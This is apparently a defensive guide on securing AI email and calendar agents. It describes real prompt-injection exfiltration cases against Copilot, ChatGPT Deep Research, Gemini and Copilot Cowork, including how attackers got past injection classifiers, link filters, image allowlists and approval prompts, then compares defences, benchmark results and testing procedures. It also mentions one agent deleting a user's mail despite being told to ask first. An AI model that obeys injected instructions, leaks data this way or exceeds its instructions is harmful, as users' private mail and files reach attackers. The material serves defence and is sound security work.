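Attacks of this kind predate the best-known cases. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot retrieve private data from the inbox and hide it as invisible characters in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Researchers published the more famous EchoLeak attack in June 2025. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and another case of his lethal trifecta.

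### Leaks through an image in Copilot's answer

Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found EchoLeak in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the group disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft. The attacker first sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved that email with internal material. Instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image, and the employee's browser loaded the image with the answer.

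As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, Copilot could not send email on its own. Microsoft had also put three safeguards in the way, and Aim Labs got past all of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one.
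- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so the data went to Teams and from there to the attacker.

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot through a similar gap. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own website that contained instructions for Copilot's enterprise search. When the employee clicked on it, Copilot searched the mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image from Bing, which Microsoft had approved as a source of images. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

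Varonis's example leaked only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain login codes. Microsoft's Mail.ReadBasic permission would not have protected these codes, because it hides the body of each message but not the subject line.

A rule that kept external mail away from Copilot could have stopped EchoLeak, because the instructions arrived by email. In the Bing attack, the instructions were in the link, so Copilot didn't have to receive a hostile message through the mailbox.

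### Leaks from the vendor's own servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a data leak that did not pass through the employee's computer. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to search the web. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and open a web address that contained them.

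Radware's early attempts failed because the agent recognised them as suspicious, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. It had the model encode the personal details before making the request, so a check on the outgoing address would find only a harmless-looking string. The encoding could also hide the data from a company's DLP rule for names or card numbers.

The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's web filter and the monitoring software on its laptops could not detect it. Radware also found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open, although ChatGPT did limit the sources of images it displayed. Radware demonstrated the technique only with Gmail but expects it to work through Outlook, calendars and shared files.

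In the other ChatGPT case from September 2025, security researcher Eito Miyamura posted a demonstration on X in which a calendar invitation made ChatGPT search the user's Gmail and leak private messages. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* explains that ChatGPT could consult a connected calendar automatically, so an ordinary question such as "What's on my calendar today?" was enough to bring the invitation into the conversation. The article does not explain how the messages were sent out, but Miyamura linked the demonstration to ChatGPT's new support for MCP tools, some of which can send or write data. The case is good evidence that an invitation can make an assistant search mail, but weaker evidence that a strictly read-only assistant would have leaked it.

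| Case | What came in | What the assistant could read | Outbound route | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | An email | The user's mail and files | An image, relayed by Teams | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (September 2025) | An email | The user's Gmail | A web page the agent opened | OpenAI, early August 2025 |
| ChatGPT invitation (September 2025) | A calendar invitation | Gmail and Google Calendar | Not reported | No vendor fix reported |
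| Copilot and Bing (June 2026) | A link the user clicked | Mail, calendar and files | An image, relayed by Bing | Microsoft, by 4 June 2026 |

All four were demonstrations, and none has a known victim. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) marks the Bing flaw as not exploited. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a weaker statement about ShadowLeak, noting only that it was not evidence of a public campaign against victims. Leaks like these are hard for a customer to notice, so the absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring.

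Severity scores are a poor guide to how much such flaws matter. On the usual scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the Bing flaw 6.5, though it labelled the Bing flaw "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database gave both 7.5. Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before that, customers could reduce the damage only by limiting who used Copilot and what it could access.

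### How a false answer does harm without a leak

The employee still has every permission that the firm withheld from the agent, and reads the briefing to act on it. A hostile email could put false information in the briefing, such as a new bank account for a supplier, a change of a client meeting to 15:00, or a new joining link for a video call. If the employee pays the wrong account, the attacker gets the money even though the agent has changed nothing and no data has left the firm.

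An assistant may make the fraud more convincing. Nassi, Cohen and Yair argue in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than the same link in a text message or email. The employee may also be unable to see where a claim came from. The EchoLeak email, for example, included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. Mistakes the model makes without an attack can be just as misleading, for instance when it confuses two threads about similar projects and gives one project's deadline as the other's.

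The firm can reduce this risk by giving the model less to write. Ordinary software can copy the time, place and joining link of each meeting from the calendar, leaving the model only the summaries. It can also list the sender and subject of every message it passed to the model, so that hidden instructions cannot remove a source. A fraudulent invitation would still appear with its fraudulent link, but next to its real organiser. For payments and passwords, employees should follow the rule they already have for suspicious email and confirm the request through a contact they know.

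### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues examined what an outsider could do to a Gemini user knowing only that person's email address. Using their own accounts, they attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant through invitations, emails and shared documents. An attack typically began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. According to the paper, an invitation that the calendar adds automatically is enough, although TechRepublic reports that the user had to accept the invitation first.

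The researchers rated the risk of each scenario by combining its impact and its likelihood. The impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. To leak a user's emails, the attacker needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a question that the user often asks (2), and can attack at any time (3). The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. Leaking emails also has a critical impact on privacy, so the overall risk is critical.

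The paper reports that 73% of the risks are high to critical, but its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71% (four critical, two very high and four high). These ratings are for a private person with a smart home, and a company would rank some scenarios differently. The researchers rate the loss of a calendar event as minor because the user can easily restore it, but a salesperson may not notice that a client meeting has disappeared. The evidence for the scenarios is also uneven. The paper describes the phishing and worm scenarios as extensions of other attacks and takes the disinformation scenario from an earlier blog post.

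Read-only access to mail and calendar would have stopped only one of the 14. The table sorts them by the tool or permission each one used.

| Scenario and rating | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Deleting or adding events (medium) | Read-only calendar access |
| Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high) or the lights (high) | No tool for controlling the home |
| Streaming video of the user, leaking emails, spreading a worm (all critical), leaking meetings (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) | No tool for opening apps and web addresses |
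| Phishing (very high), offensive text (high), spam (medium), disinformation (low) | None of these restrictions, because an answer is enough |

Without the two extra tools, nine of the 14 scenarios would fail, and read-only calendar access would stop one more. The other four need only the text of the assistant's answer. The disinformation scenario also used Gemini's long-term memory. Switching that off would stop a false statement from returning in later conversations, but not from appearing the first time.

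Google received the findings in February 2025 and deployed several defences before publication, including more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks against its live products.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences would lower every risk to medium or less. They assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. They did not test this assumption, and it looks optimistic because rewording the attack was enough to make most attempts succeed in the 2026 tests of mailbox agents.

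### Answers that reach people without access to the mail

Data can also reach the wrong people without leaving the company. Kundan Kolhe, who works on AI agents at the identity software company Okta, gives an example from a paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A finance chief connects an agent to a Slack channel, and a junior analyst asks it about the compensation budget. The agent has the finance chief's access, so it retrieves the salary files and posts an answer that shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

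Nobody attacked the agent, and every permission check gave the correct result. The service checked whether the finance chief could open the files, but nothing checked who would read the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes working out what every member of the channel is allowed to see before retrieving anything, and giving the agent access to only that. Okta has a commercial interest in this remedy, but the reasoning is sound, because if the agent never retrieves the salary file, no filter has to remove the salary from its answer.

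Usually only the owner can open a personal mailbox, so the agent should refuse to use personal mail in a channel with even one other member. An administrator can enforce this without any permission software by allowing a mailbox agent to answer only in private conversations, but then a team can't ask the agent a question together. A shared mailbox such as "invoices" can be an exception if everyone in the channel already has access to it.

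The example firm's briefing goes only to its owner, but employees can forward it. Because it condenses a morning's correspondence into one message, the firm should tell employees to treat it as confidential.

Shared channels can also leak data through web addresses. Slack fetches the links that people and agents post to show previews. Kolhe describes how Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used this in July 2025 against Anthropic's MCP server for Slack. A misdirected agent could post a link with private data in its address, and Slack would request the link without anyone clicking on it. Anthropic archived the server without repairing it. A company that still lets an agent post to a channel should turn off link previews for the agent's messages.

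### Closing the web, link and image routes

The most dependable measure is to give an agent access to mail or the web, but not both. This would have stopped ShadowLeak, whatever the malicious email contained. The firm's briefing doesn't need the web, but a sales team might want an agent that reads a client's email and looks up the client's latest results. The team could use a separate agent for the web research and type the client's name into it themselves, because a mail agent that wrote the search request could include private text in it.

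When an agent does need the web, an administrator can restrict it to listed addresses. Such a list failed in both EchoLeak and the Bing case because an approved Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address. Varonis advises companies to treat any listed site that fetches addresses on request as an outbound route. A list can also go out of date. Salesforce's agent platform still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and according to Kolhe it cost $5 to buy. Whoever maintains the list should check who owns each domain and what its services do, which takes far more work than listing names. In a finished product such as Copilot, the vendor controls the list of image sources.

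Removing images and links from answers prevents leaks that depend on displaying them to the employee. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon addressed a similar leak in Q, its assistant for businesses, by no longer displaying links. The removal has to happen before any of the answer appears on the screen, since the safeguard in the Bing case acted too late. Employees then can't click through to the original email, but software can restore those links by building them from each message's identifier, so that the model never writes an address.

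This matters for the example firm because it delivers the briefing by email or chat. Mail programs can load external images, and many turn a written web address into a clickable link. The delivery software should therefore send plain text and remove every web address the model wrote.

Default-deny rules apply the same idea to the agent's network by blocking every outgoing connection that an administrator hasn't allowed. Help Net Security reports that Google's Agent Gateway, a control point for agents on Google Cloud, works this way and also screens requests for prompt injection. The firm's briefing agent would need connections only to the model, the mail and calendar services, and the delivery software. Setting up the rules takes effort, and a new tool will fail until someone adds its address. Data can still leak through an allowed service if the attacker has an account there and the agent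 can run code that uploads to it.

Which rule applies depends on where the request starts. A firm's network rules cover an agent that runs on the firm's own systems, but they didn't cover Deep Research, which ran on OpenAI's. They also don't affect an image that loads in the employee's browser. In the table, "blocked" assumes that no allowed site forwards requests.

| Control | Image in the answer | Link the employee clicks | Page the agent opens | False answer |
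|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web tool | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Browser loads images only from listed addresses | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| No remote images in answers | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| No links written by the model | Open | Blocked | Open | Open, but without a link to click |
| Default-deny rules on the agent's own network | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Answers only in private conversations | Open | Open | Open | Open |

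The last control addresses a different problem, the colleagues who shouldn't see the answer. No setting in the table prevents a false answer.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking external text so that the model treats it as information, not instructions. They suggest that strict separation could have stopped EchoLeak. Marking takes little effort and is worth having, but it barely helped in the 2026 mailbox tests, so the firm should close the outbound routes first.

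### What OpenAI's Lockdown Mode covers

OpenAI sells several of these controls ready-made as Lockdown Mode, which limits the connections through which ChatGPT could send data out if it were misdirected. OpenAI introduced the mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans and extended it to personal and small business accounts in June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

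As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep Research and agent mode are off.
- It cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload them.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, connect to the network.

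The restriction on web pages works because no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server has nothing to record. Lockdown Mode disables both Deep Research and live browsing, and either restriction alone would have stopped ShadowLeak.

Lockdown Mode's effect on connected mailboxes depends on the type of account. On personal and small business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, the administrator has to decide which connected apps and actions to leave on, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app. An employee using it could therefore still have a Gmail connector that sends mail.

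OpenAI ranks app actions by risk. It advises against enabling any actions in an untrusted app, including read actions. It also advises against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result, which would rule out sending email or inviting outsiders. Read actions in trusted apps count as medium risk because they give an attacker little opportunity to move data out but give the agent access to data worth stealing. By this ranking, a read-only Gmail connector is acceptable with caution, provided the administrator also removes the other apps through which email data could leak.

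OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. A company could reasonably apply it to everyone who connects a mailbox, since those accounts contain both private mail and text written by outsiders. Administrators assign the mode through a role, and its restrictions apply even if another of the employee's roles would allow more. The people affected lose Deep Research for all their work, including tasks unrelated to email, and some of them will ask for an exception.

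Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an employee who connects a mailbox there needs separate network restrictions. It also does not change ChatGPT's memory or conversation sharing. OpenAI does not promise that the mode prevents every leak and acknowledges that hostile text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

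## Allowing some actions under approval and conditional rules

The example firm can block its agents from sending or changing anything, because neither of their tasks requires it. But an agent for a customer service team that answers 200 routine emails a day has to send at least some of the replies to save much time, and the administrator has to decide which ones it may send.

An administrator can require a person to approve each action or set a conditional rule, which might check whether the recipient's address came from the employee or from an incoming email. Some systems combine the two and ask a person only when an action fails the condition.

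### How approval works in Microsoft's and Google's products

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, described approval as the agent's "primary safety mechanism". Approval applies to sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files.

A dialog shows the employee what Cowork is about to do. According to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, when Cowork was still in preview, the dialog previews emails, Teams messages and meetings but only summarizes some other actions. The employee can also open the technical details of the call. Medium-risk and high-risk actions have a risk label, and a new mail rule gets a card that describes what the rule will do.

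The employee can approve the action once or cancel it. If they cancel, Cowork continues with the rest of the task. "Approve All" approves every pending action at once, and "Don't ask again" skips the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. One conversation can include many emails, so an administrator should test whether choosing "Don't ask again" for an email to a colleague also lets Cowork send the next email to a stranger without asking.

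Google offers a narrower setting in Workspace Studio, its tool for building automations without code. At first, these automations could draft an email but not send one. In August 2026, Google added steps that act without the user, along with settings to restrict them. An administrator can disable particular types of step, turn off webhooks (automatic web requests to other services), or require the user's confirmation for any step that shares data externally. The confirmation requirement doesn't cover emails sent only to colleagues.

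Google's data loss prevention rules for Studio can be more selective, blocking an automation or requiring a review depending on which data it used and who can see the result. These rules require a more expensive subscription, such as Enterprise Standard, whereas the confirmation setting is also available to Business Starter customers.

Google says its MCP servers and command-line program have built-in user confirmations for outside agents, and Help Net Security reports that these cover sending email. Before relying on them, an administrator should use a test account to check that a confirmation also appears when an agent changes who can see a file or edits many items at once.

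In all these products, software holds the action until somebody answers. This is different from telling the model to ask first, as Summer Yue did before her agent deleted her mail. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a similar control for Copilot Studio as in development. Agent builders will be able to require approval for individual tools, and the pause won't depend on the agent's instructions.

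### The messages that Cowork sent without approval

An approval rule only guards against actions that trigger it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages without approval when the recipient was the employee using it. Employees had no setting to change this.

Letting an agent message its own user without approval can expose data to outsiders, even though the user can already see that data. Outlook and Teams messages can contain images from outside websites, and opening such a message sends a request to those websites. PromptArmor, a security company, showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork send its user a message that leaked links to the user's files when opened. The links worked for anyone who had them, so an attacker could then download the files. Cowork never asked for approval, and its record of the task did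 not show what the message contained.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, a small number but enough to show that it didn't depend on luck. Cowork was choosing automatically between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, the attack leaked more documents because the model searched more thoroughly for relevant files.

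Willison (2026) highlighted the finding on 26 May and said that preventing this kind of data theft was still the biggest challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor treats the exemption as a risk in Cowork's design, not a specific bug, and reported a separate vulnerability to Microsoft. It reports no response from Microsoft on the exemption. Microsoft's June description of Cowork still claimed that approval "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". Unless Microsoft had removed the exemption by then, that claim was wrong, since nobody can recall a file that an attacker has downloaded. Microsoft's training page *Explore how Cowork works* says more cautiously that sensitive actions "typically pause for approval".

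PromptArmor recommends reducing the number of files that employees, and therefore Cowork, can open. Administrators can also block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. But employees can then view those files only in a browser, not in the desktop versions of Word or Excel.

Scheduled tasks make the exemption more dangerous. Cowork can run a prompt every morning or every Friday without the employee present, so a hidden instruction can take effect repeatedly before anyone notices.

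In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al. (2025) advise against an exemption for emails to colleagues. They accept that it would keep data inside the organisation, but an attacker could still make the agent email a colleague and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. PromptArmor's finding suggests that data could leave even then, if an internal message can load an outside image.

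### How much a person's approval catches

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect confirmation to prevent many attacks if the user is vigilant enough. An approver who reads the preview can notice a wrong recipient or a strange paragraph. Checking the preview is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, which would have to read the whole email aloud.

Even a careful approver can't see some attacks. An email can contain characters that the screen doesn't display, and a misdirected agent can use them to encode private data in a reply that looks ordinary. Conventional software can remove these characters before it creates the preview, so that the approver sees everything that will be sent.

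The approver also has to keep paying attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and there is little direct evidence of how often it happens with mailbox agents. Zhu and colleagues counted prompts in their simulation but did not measure how carefully people read them.

A rough calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose the customer service agent drafts 200 replies a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the approver spends 30 seconds on each draft, approval takes 100 minutes a day, and the approver reads 198 good drafts to find two bad ones. At three seconds each, approval takes only ten minutes, but nobody can check an email against a customer's question in three seconds. Attacks are probably much rarer than mistakes, so an approver may go months without seeing an attack.

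Approval suits actions that are rare and easy to judge. It works better for a single invitation to a new outside address than for 200 similar emails. The approval request should show what the employee needs to check, such as whether the recipient is outside the company and where the agent found the address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise suggest that tracing data to its source could make human checks more effective.

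### Three designs for an email and calendar assistant

One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes an assistant with the same access to mail and calendar as its user. It answers questions about projects, tells the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, and replies to emails with the information the sender wants. The researchers' guiding principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

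The first design asks the user to confirm every consequential action. The second makes the assistant write a plan before it reads any mail. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read today's calendar and then email John. Malicious text in a calendar event cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both, but it can still change what the email says.

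Their third design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The first plans the task and calls the tools but never sees text from outside, which a second model with no tools reads instead. Ordinary software stores the second model's output under a label, which the first model can refer to without reading the output. Instructions in a hostile email therefore cannot reach the model that calls the tools.

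| Design | What a hostile email can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Cause any action that the user recognises as wrong | Hide data in an action that looks right |
| Plan first | Add or replace an action | Change the text of an email, and the recipient if the plan has to look it up |
| Two models | Reach the model that calls tools | Change the text that the second model writes, and leak whatever that model can see |

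All three designs have trouble when the assistant replies to an attacker's email. The user wants a reply, the plan includes one, and the recipient is correct, but hidden text in the email could still make the assistant search for other private information and include it in the reply.

With two models, an administrator can limit the damage by controlling what the second model receives. The customer service team could give it only the customer's own record and the company's published help pages. A misdirected reply would then contain little that the recipient shouldn't see, although it could still be false or offensive.

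The researchers expect planning first and using two models to make this assistant only slightly less useful, because for most requests the user's own words, rather than text from outside, determine which actions it takes. But planning well without having read the mail is difficult, and smaller models often failed at it in the tests reported below.

### Rules that depend on where the data came from

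A fixed plan is not enough to protect an agent when one of the plan's values comes from a message. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on CaMeL, a defence that combines a fixed plan with two models. In the example, a homeowner asks a smart home agent to let in their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. The agent correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker's text in the message supplies a different ID, so the agent follows its plan and grants access to the wrong person.

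A data-origin rule closes this gap by checking where a value came from. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a system that does this without using a model to write rules. Suppose an employee types "Send tomorrow's agenda to anna@example.com".

1. The model sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It commits to one action that changes or sends something: an email to anna@example.com, with the text still to come.
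2. The agent reads tomorrow's calendar. One event contains an outsider's instruction to send the agenda to a different address.
3. The model writes the email, using the request and the calendar.
4. Ordinary code checks that the email was in the plan and that its recipient exactly matches an address in the request. Both are true, so the email goes to Anna. The code would reject a second email or a different recipient.

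Suppose the employee types "Send tomorrow's agenda to the person who asked for it this morning". The address appears only in the incoming message, so CapLite holds the email and prompts the employee to confirm the address. The code checks only where the address came from, so the prompt appears whether the address is Anna's or an attacker's. CapLite prompts the employee only in this case, which needs judgement, and the employee has only the address to check.

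CapLite uses tools' names and descriptions to determine which ones need this check. A tool counts as read-only if both its name and its description begin with a verb such as "get", "search" or "list". If either begins with a verb such as "send", "create" or "delete", the tool counts as a writing tool. CapLite refuses any tool that fits neither group. For example, its list of writing verbs doesn't include "forward", so a tool named "forward event" would not work until somebody added the verb or changed the description. Refusing unfamiliar tools is inconvenient but safer than allowing them.

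CapLite checks recipients, amounts, web addresses and item identifiers, but not free text, dates or times. A hostile message could therefore still change the wording of an email or move a meeting from 14:00 to 15:00. Checking identifiers also causes extra prompts for calendar actions. If an employee asks the agent to cancel "the Thursday meeting", the event's identifier is in the calendar but not in the request, so CapLite has to ask the employee. If the prompt shows which event the agent has chosen, the employee could also catch it deleting the whole weekly series by mistake.

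Ji and colleagues take a coarser approach with SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, meaning that it enforces fixed rules that neither the agent nor its user can override. An administrator labels each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. SEAgent tracks how information flows between tools and checks each new call against the rules. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions after the agent has read unverified outside content. Another blocks the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

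These rules could be too strict for a mailbox agent. If the administrator labels the inbox as sensitive personal data, the second rule blocks every reply that draws on it. SEAgent lets the administrator change "deny" to "ask" or make an exception for trusted recipients, but then many ordinary replies would need approval. When a user answers an approval prompt with "always allow this pattern", SEAgent creates a permanent exception, whereas Cowork's "Don't ask again" applies only until the conversation ends.

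SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, so a forgotten rule leaves an action open. A wrong label can also leave an action open. In one test, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. However, anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so this label would also let an attacker's text through.

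A rule based on where data came from must also define how long that data restricts the agent's later actions. If the software keeps a record of everything the agent has read, a web search in the morning can block an unrelated email in the afternoon. If it deletes the record of the search while the results are still in the model's input, it misses an instruction in those results that takes effect later. SEAgent clears both the record and the model's input after each request, then restores only the earlier items that the next request needs, along with the record of where they came from.

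### What the tests measured

Researchers usually compare such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. The version that Xu and colleagues used combines 97 tasks with hostile instructions to make 949 test cases. The benchmark records whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the agent still completed the user's task. Both measures matter because a defence that refuses everything would block all the attacks but complete no tasks.

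Xu and colleagues tested CapLite and several other defences with 15 open-weight models. Thirteen were small, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the largest had 35 billion. CaMeL had the model write a program for the task, and a separate interpreter ran it while tracking where each value came from. Progent, which also appeared in the 2026 mailbox tests, had the model write a list of permitted calls and update it during the task.

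| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% |

Progent preserved the most work but let some attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Its weak point was the policy, which the model writes and code then enforces, including any mistakes. Larger models did not help, and within the Qwen3 family the share of successful attacks under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, which followed hostile instructions more readily.

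CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the models often wrote programs that didn't run. This happened in 68% of cases on Granite-4.2-8B. With CaMeL, the models also processed more than three times as much text per task as they did without a defence.

CapLite let no attack through in 13,935 cases, but it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. When there was no attack, tasks most often failed because the model had left a necessary action out of its plan, and CapLite doesn't let it add actions later. Requests for confirmation caused 8% to 12% of those failures. Nobody answered these requests in the test, so CapLite would complete somewhat more tasks with an employee there to respond.

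The loss was substantial even with the most capable model on the list, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Under attack, it completed 77.9% of tasks with no defence, 71.7% with Progent, 47.5% with CaMeL and 46.2% with CapLite. Progent let through 22 of 929 attacks on this model, or 2.4%. A company might accept that rate for tentative calendar entries, but probably not for outgoing mail, because an attacker can easily send 100 emails.

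Xu and colleagues also tested eight of the models with parts of CapLite removed. Without the final check on each action, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. With that check in place, but with the model able to add actions after reading outside text, 53 succeeded. An administrator who builds a similar rule therefore needs both the fixed plan and the check on values.

CapLite's developers ran the competing systems themselves, using smaller models than the hosted ones that CaMeL and Progent were mainly designed for. CaMeL may well complete many more tasks with a leading commercial model. The results are better evidence of the danger of letting a weak model write its own security policy than of how well CaMeL can perform.

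Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent separately on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases without a defence and in none with SEAgent. The undefended agent was much easier to attack than the average agent in the CapLite tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. SEAgent's result also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was measured with a different benchmark, API-Bank. The share of correct tool calls rose from 70% to 75% in tasks with one tool, fell from 79% to 71% with two, and rose from 63% to 68% with three or more. These results suggest little loss overall, but they don't show how many of AgentDojo's email tasks could still be completed under a rule against sending mail after reading sensitive data.

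AgentDojo's main limitation is that its standard attacks use fixed wording, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt. Xu and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues (2025), who showed that adaptive attacks defeat defences inside the model. They also cite Narisetty and colleagues (2026), who argue that defences outside the model haven't been tested enough against adaptive attacks either, and who ran such attacks on Progent. The 2026 mailbox tests support this concern, since Progent weakened the attack designed for mailboxes but did not stop it.

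CapLite is less exposed to clever wording because its final check compares values instead of interpreting text. Xu and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at its design, and all 272 attempts failed. But an attacker who knows the rule can exploit what it doesn't check, such as the body of a permitted email. One of AgentDojo's attacks asks only for a particular sentence in the agent's answer. CapLite offers no defence against this attack, and the researchers left its 20 test cases out of the success rate. The 0% in the table therefore means that no attack caused a forbidden action, but an attack could still do harm without causing one.

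### When to block the action instead

A conditional rule is worth having only if the actions it permits save enough work to justify building, testing and maintaining it. The example firm arranges 400 meetings a week with clients and suppliers, about one per employee, and each invitation takes a minute to send by hand. If the agent prepared the invitations and employees took 15 seconds to approve each one, the firm would save five hours a week, or 45 seconds per employee. The firm should keep the block, because that saving is too small to justify letting an agent write to outsiders and relying on 400 people to read every approval prompt.

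The same reasoning applies to forwarding rules, which an agent almost never needs to create. Even with Cowork's detailed card, one careless approval could send an employee's mail to an attacker for months.

Blocking an action is also better when nobody will be available to answer an approval request, as in a scheduled task, or when the software cannot inspect the part of the action that matters, such as the comment in a meeting reply.

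A recruiter who arranges 30 interviews a day would spend half an hour sending invitations by hand. If the recruiter selects each candidate, the software can take the address from that selection, fill in a standard text and send the invitation without asking for approval. It needs to hold an invitation for approval only if the agent found the address in an incoming email. If there are three of those a day, the recruiter can check each one properly.

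## Testing the settings, watching the agent and withdrawing access

Documentation can be wrong or out of date, and even a correctly configured product can fail, as Copilot did in fault CW1226324. The example firm should therefore test its settings before it connects the first 20 volunteers.

The agent needs two kinds of test. A permission test uses the agent's own token to attempt every operation the firm has forbidden, and it passes if the mail or calendar service rejects them all. A behaviour test puts harmless, marked instructions in test messages and calendar events, lets the agent work as usual, and checks whether any data leaks.

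### Testing what the token permits

The administrator should test permissions with an ordinary program rather than by asking the agent to take forbidden actions, because the agent could decline to send an email even if its token permits sending. The program calls the service directly with the agent's token for a test account. It tries to send a message, save a draft, move mail to the trash, invite an outside test address, answer an invitation, forward a meeting and create a forwarding rule.

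A refused call shows that the restriction works only if the missing permission caused the refusal. A badly written request or an expired token also makes the call fail, so the test appears to pass. To rule out these causes, the program should first read a message with the same token to check that the token works. It should then make the forbidden calls with another test token that has the permissions, to check that the calls are written correctly.

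On Microsoft 365, the administrator can look up refusals in the Graph activity logs. Microsoft says these logs record the application, token scopes and status code for each request. A 403 normally means the service accepted the token but refused the operation, while a 401 suggests a problem with the token.

Testing each forbidden operation once is almost enough, provided the service returns a valid refusal. The service compares the token with a fixed list of permissions, so neither the model nor the wording of an email affects the result. Repeating the same call gives the same result unless somebody has changed the permissions or the service. The test takes a few minutes, and the firm can run it every night.

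### Testing how the agent behaves

To test the agent's behaviour, the firm fills a test mailbox with invented messages, some containing a unique code. An outside account then sends emails and invitations with instructions for the agent to pass the code on. The tester asks the agent ordinary questions or waits for the morning briefing, because an instruction in a calendar event has no effect until the agent reads it.

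The tester has to check every outbound route, including those that the settings should have closed:

- the inbox and calendar of the outside account
- the test mailbox's own drafts, sent mail, events and rules
- any message the agent sends to its own user, since Copilot Cowork sent these without approval
- the briefing itself, opened in the mail program that employees use, with its normal image settings
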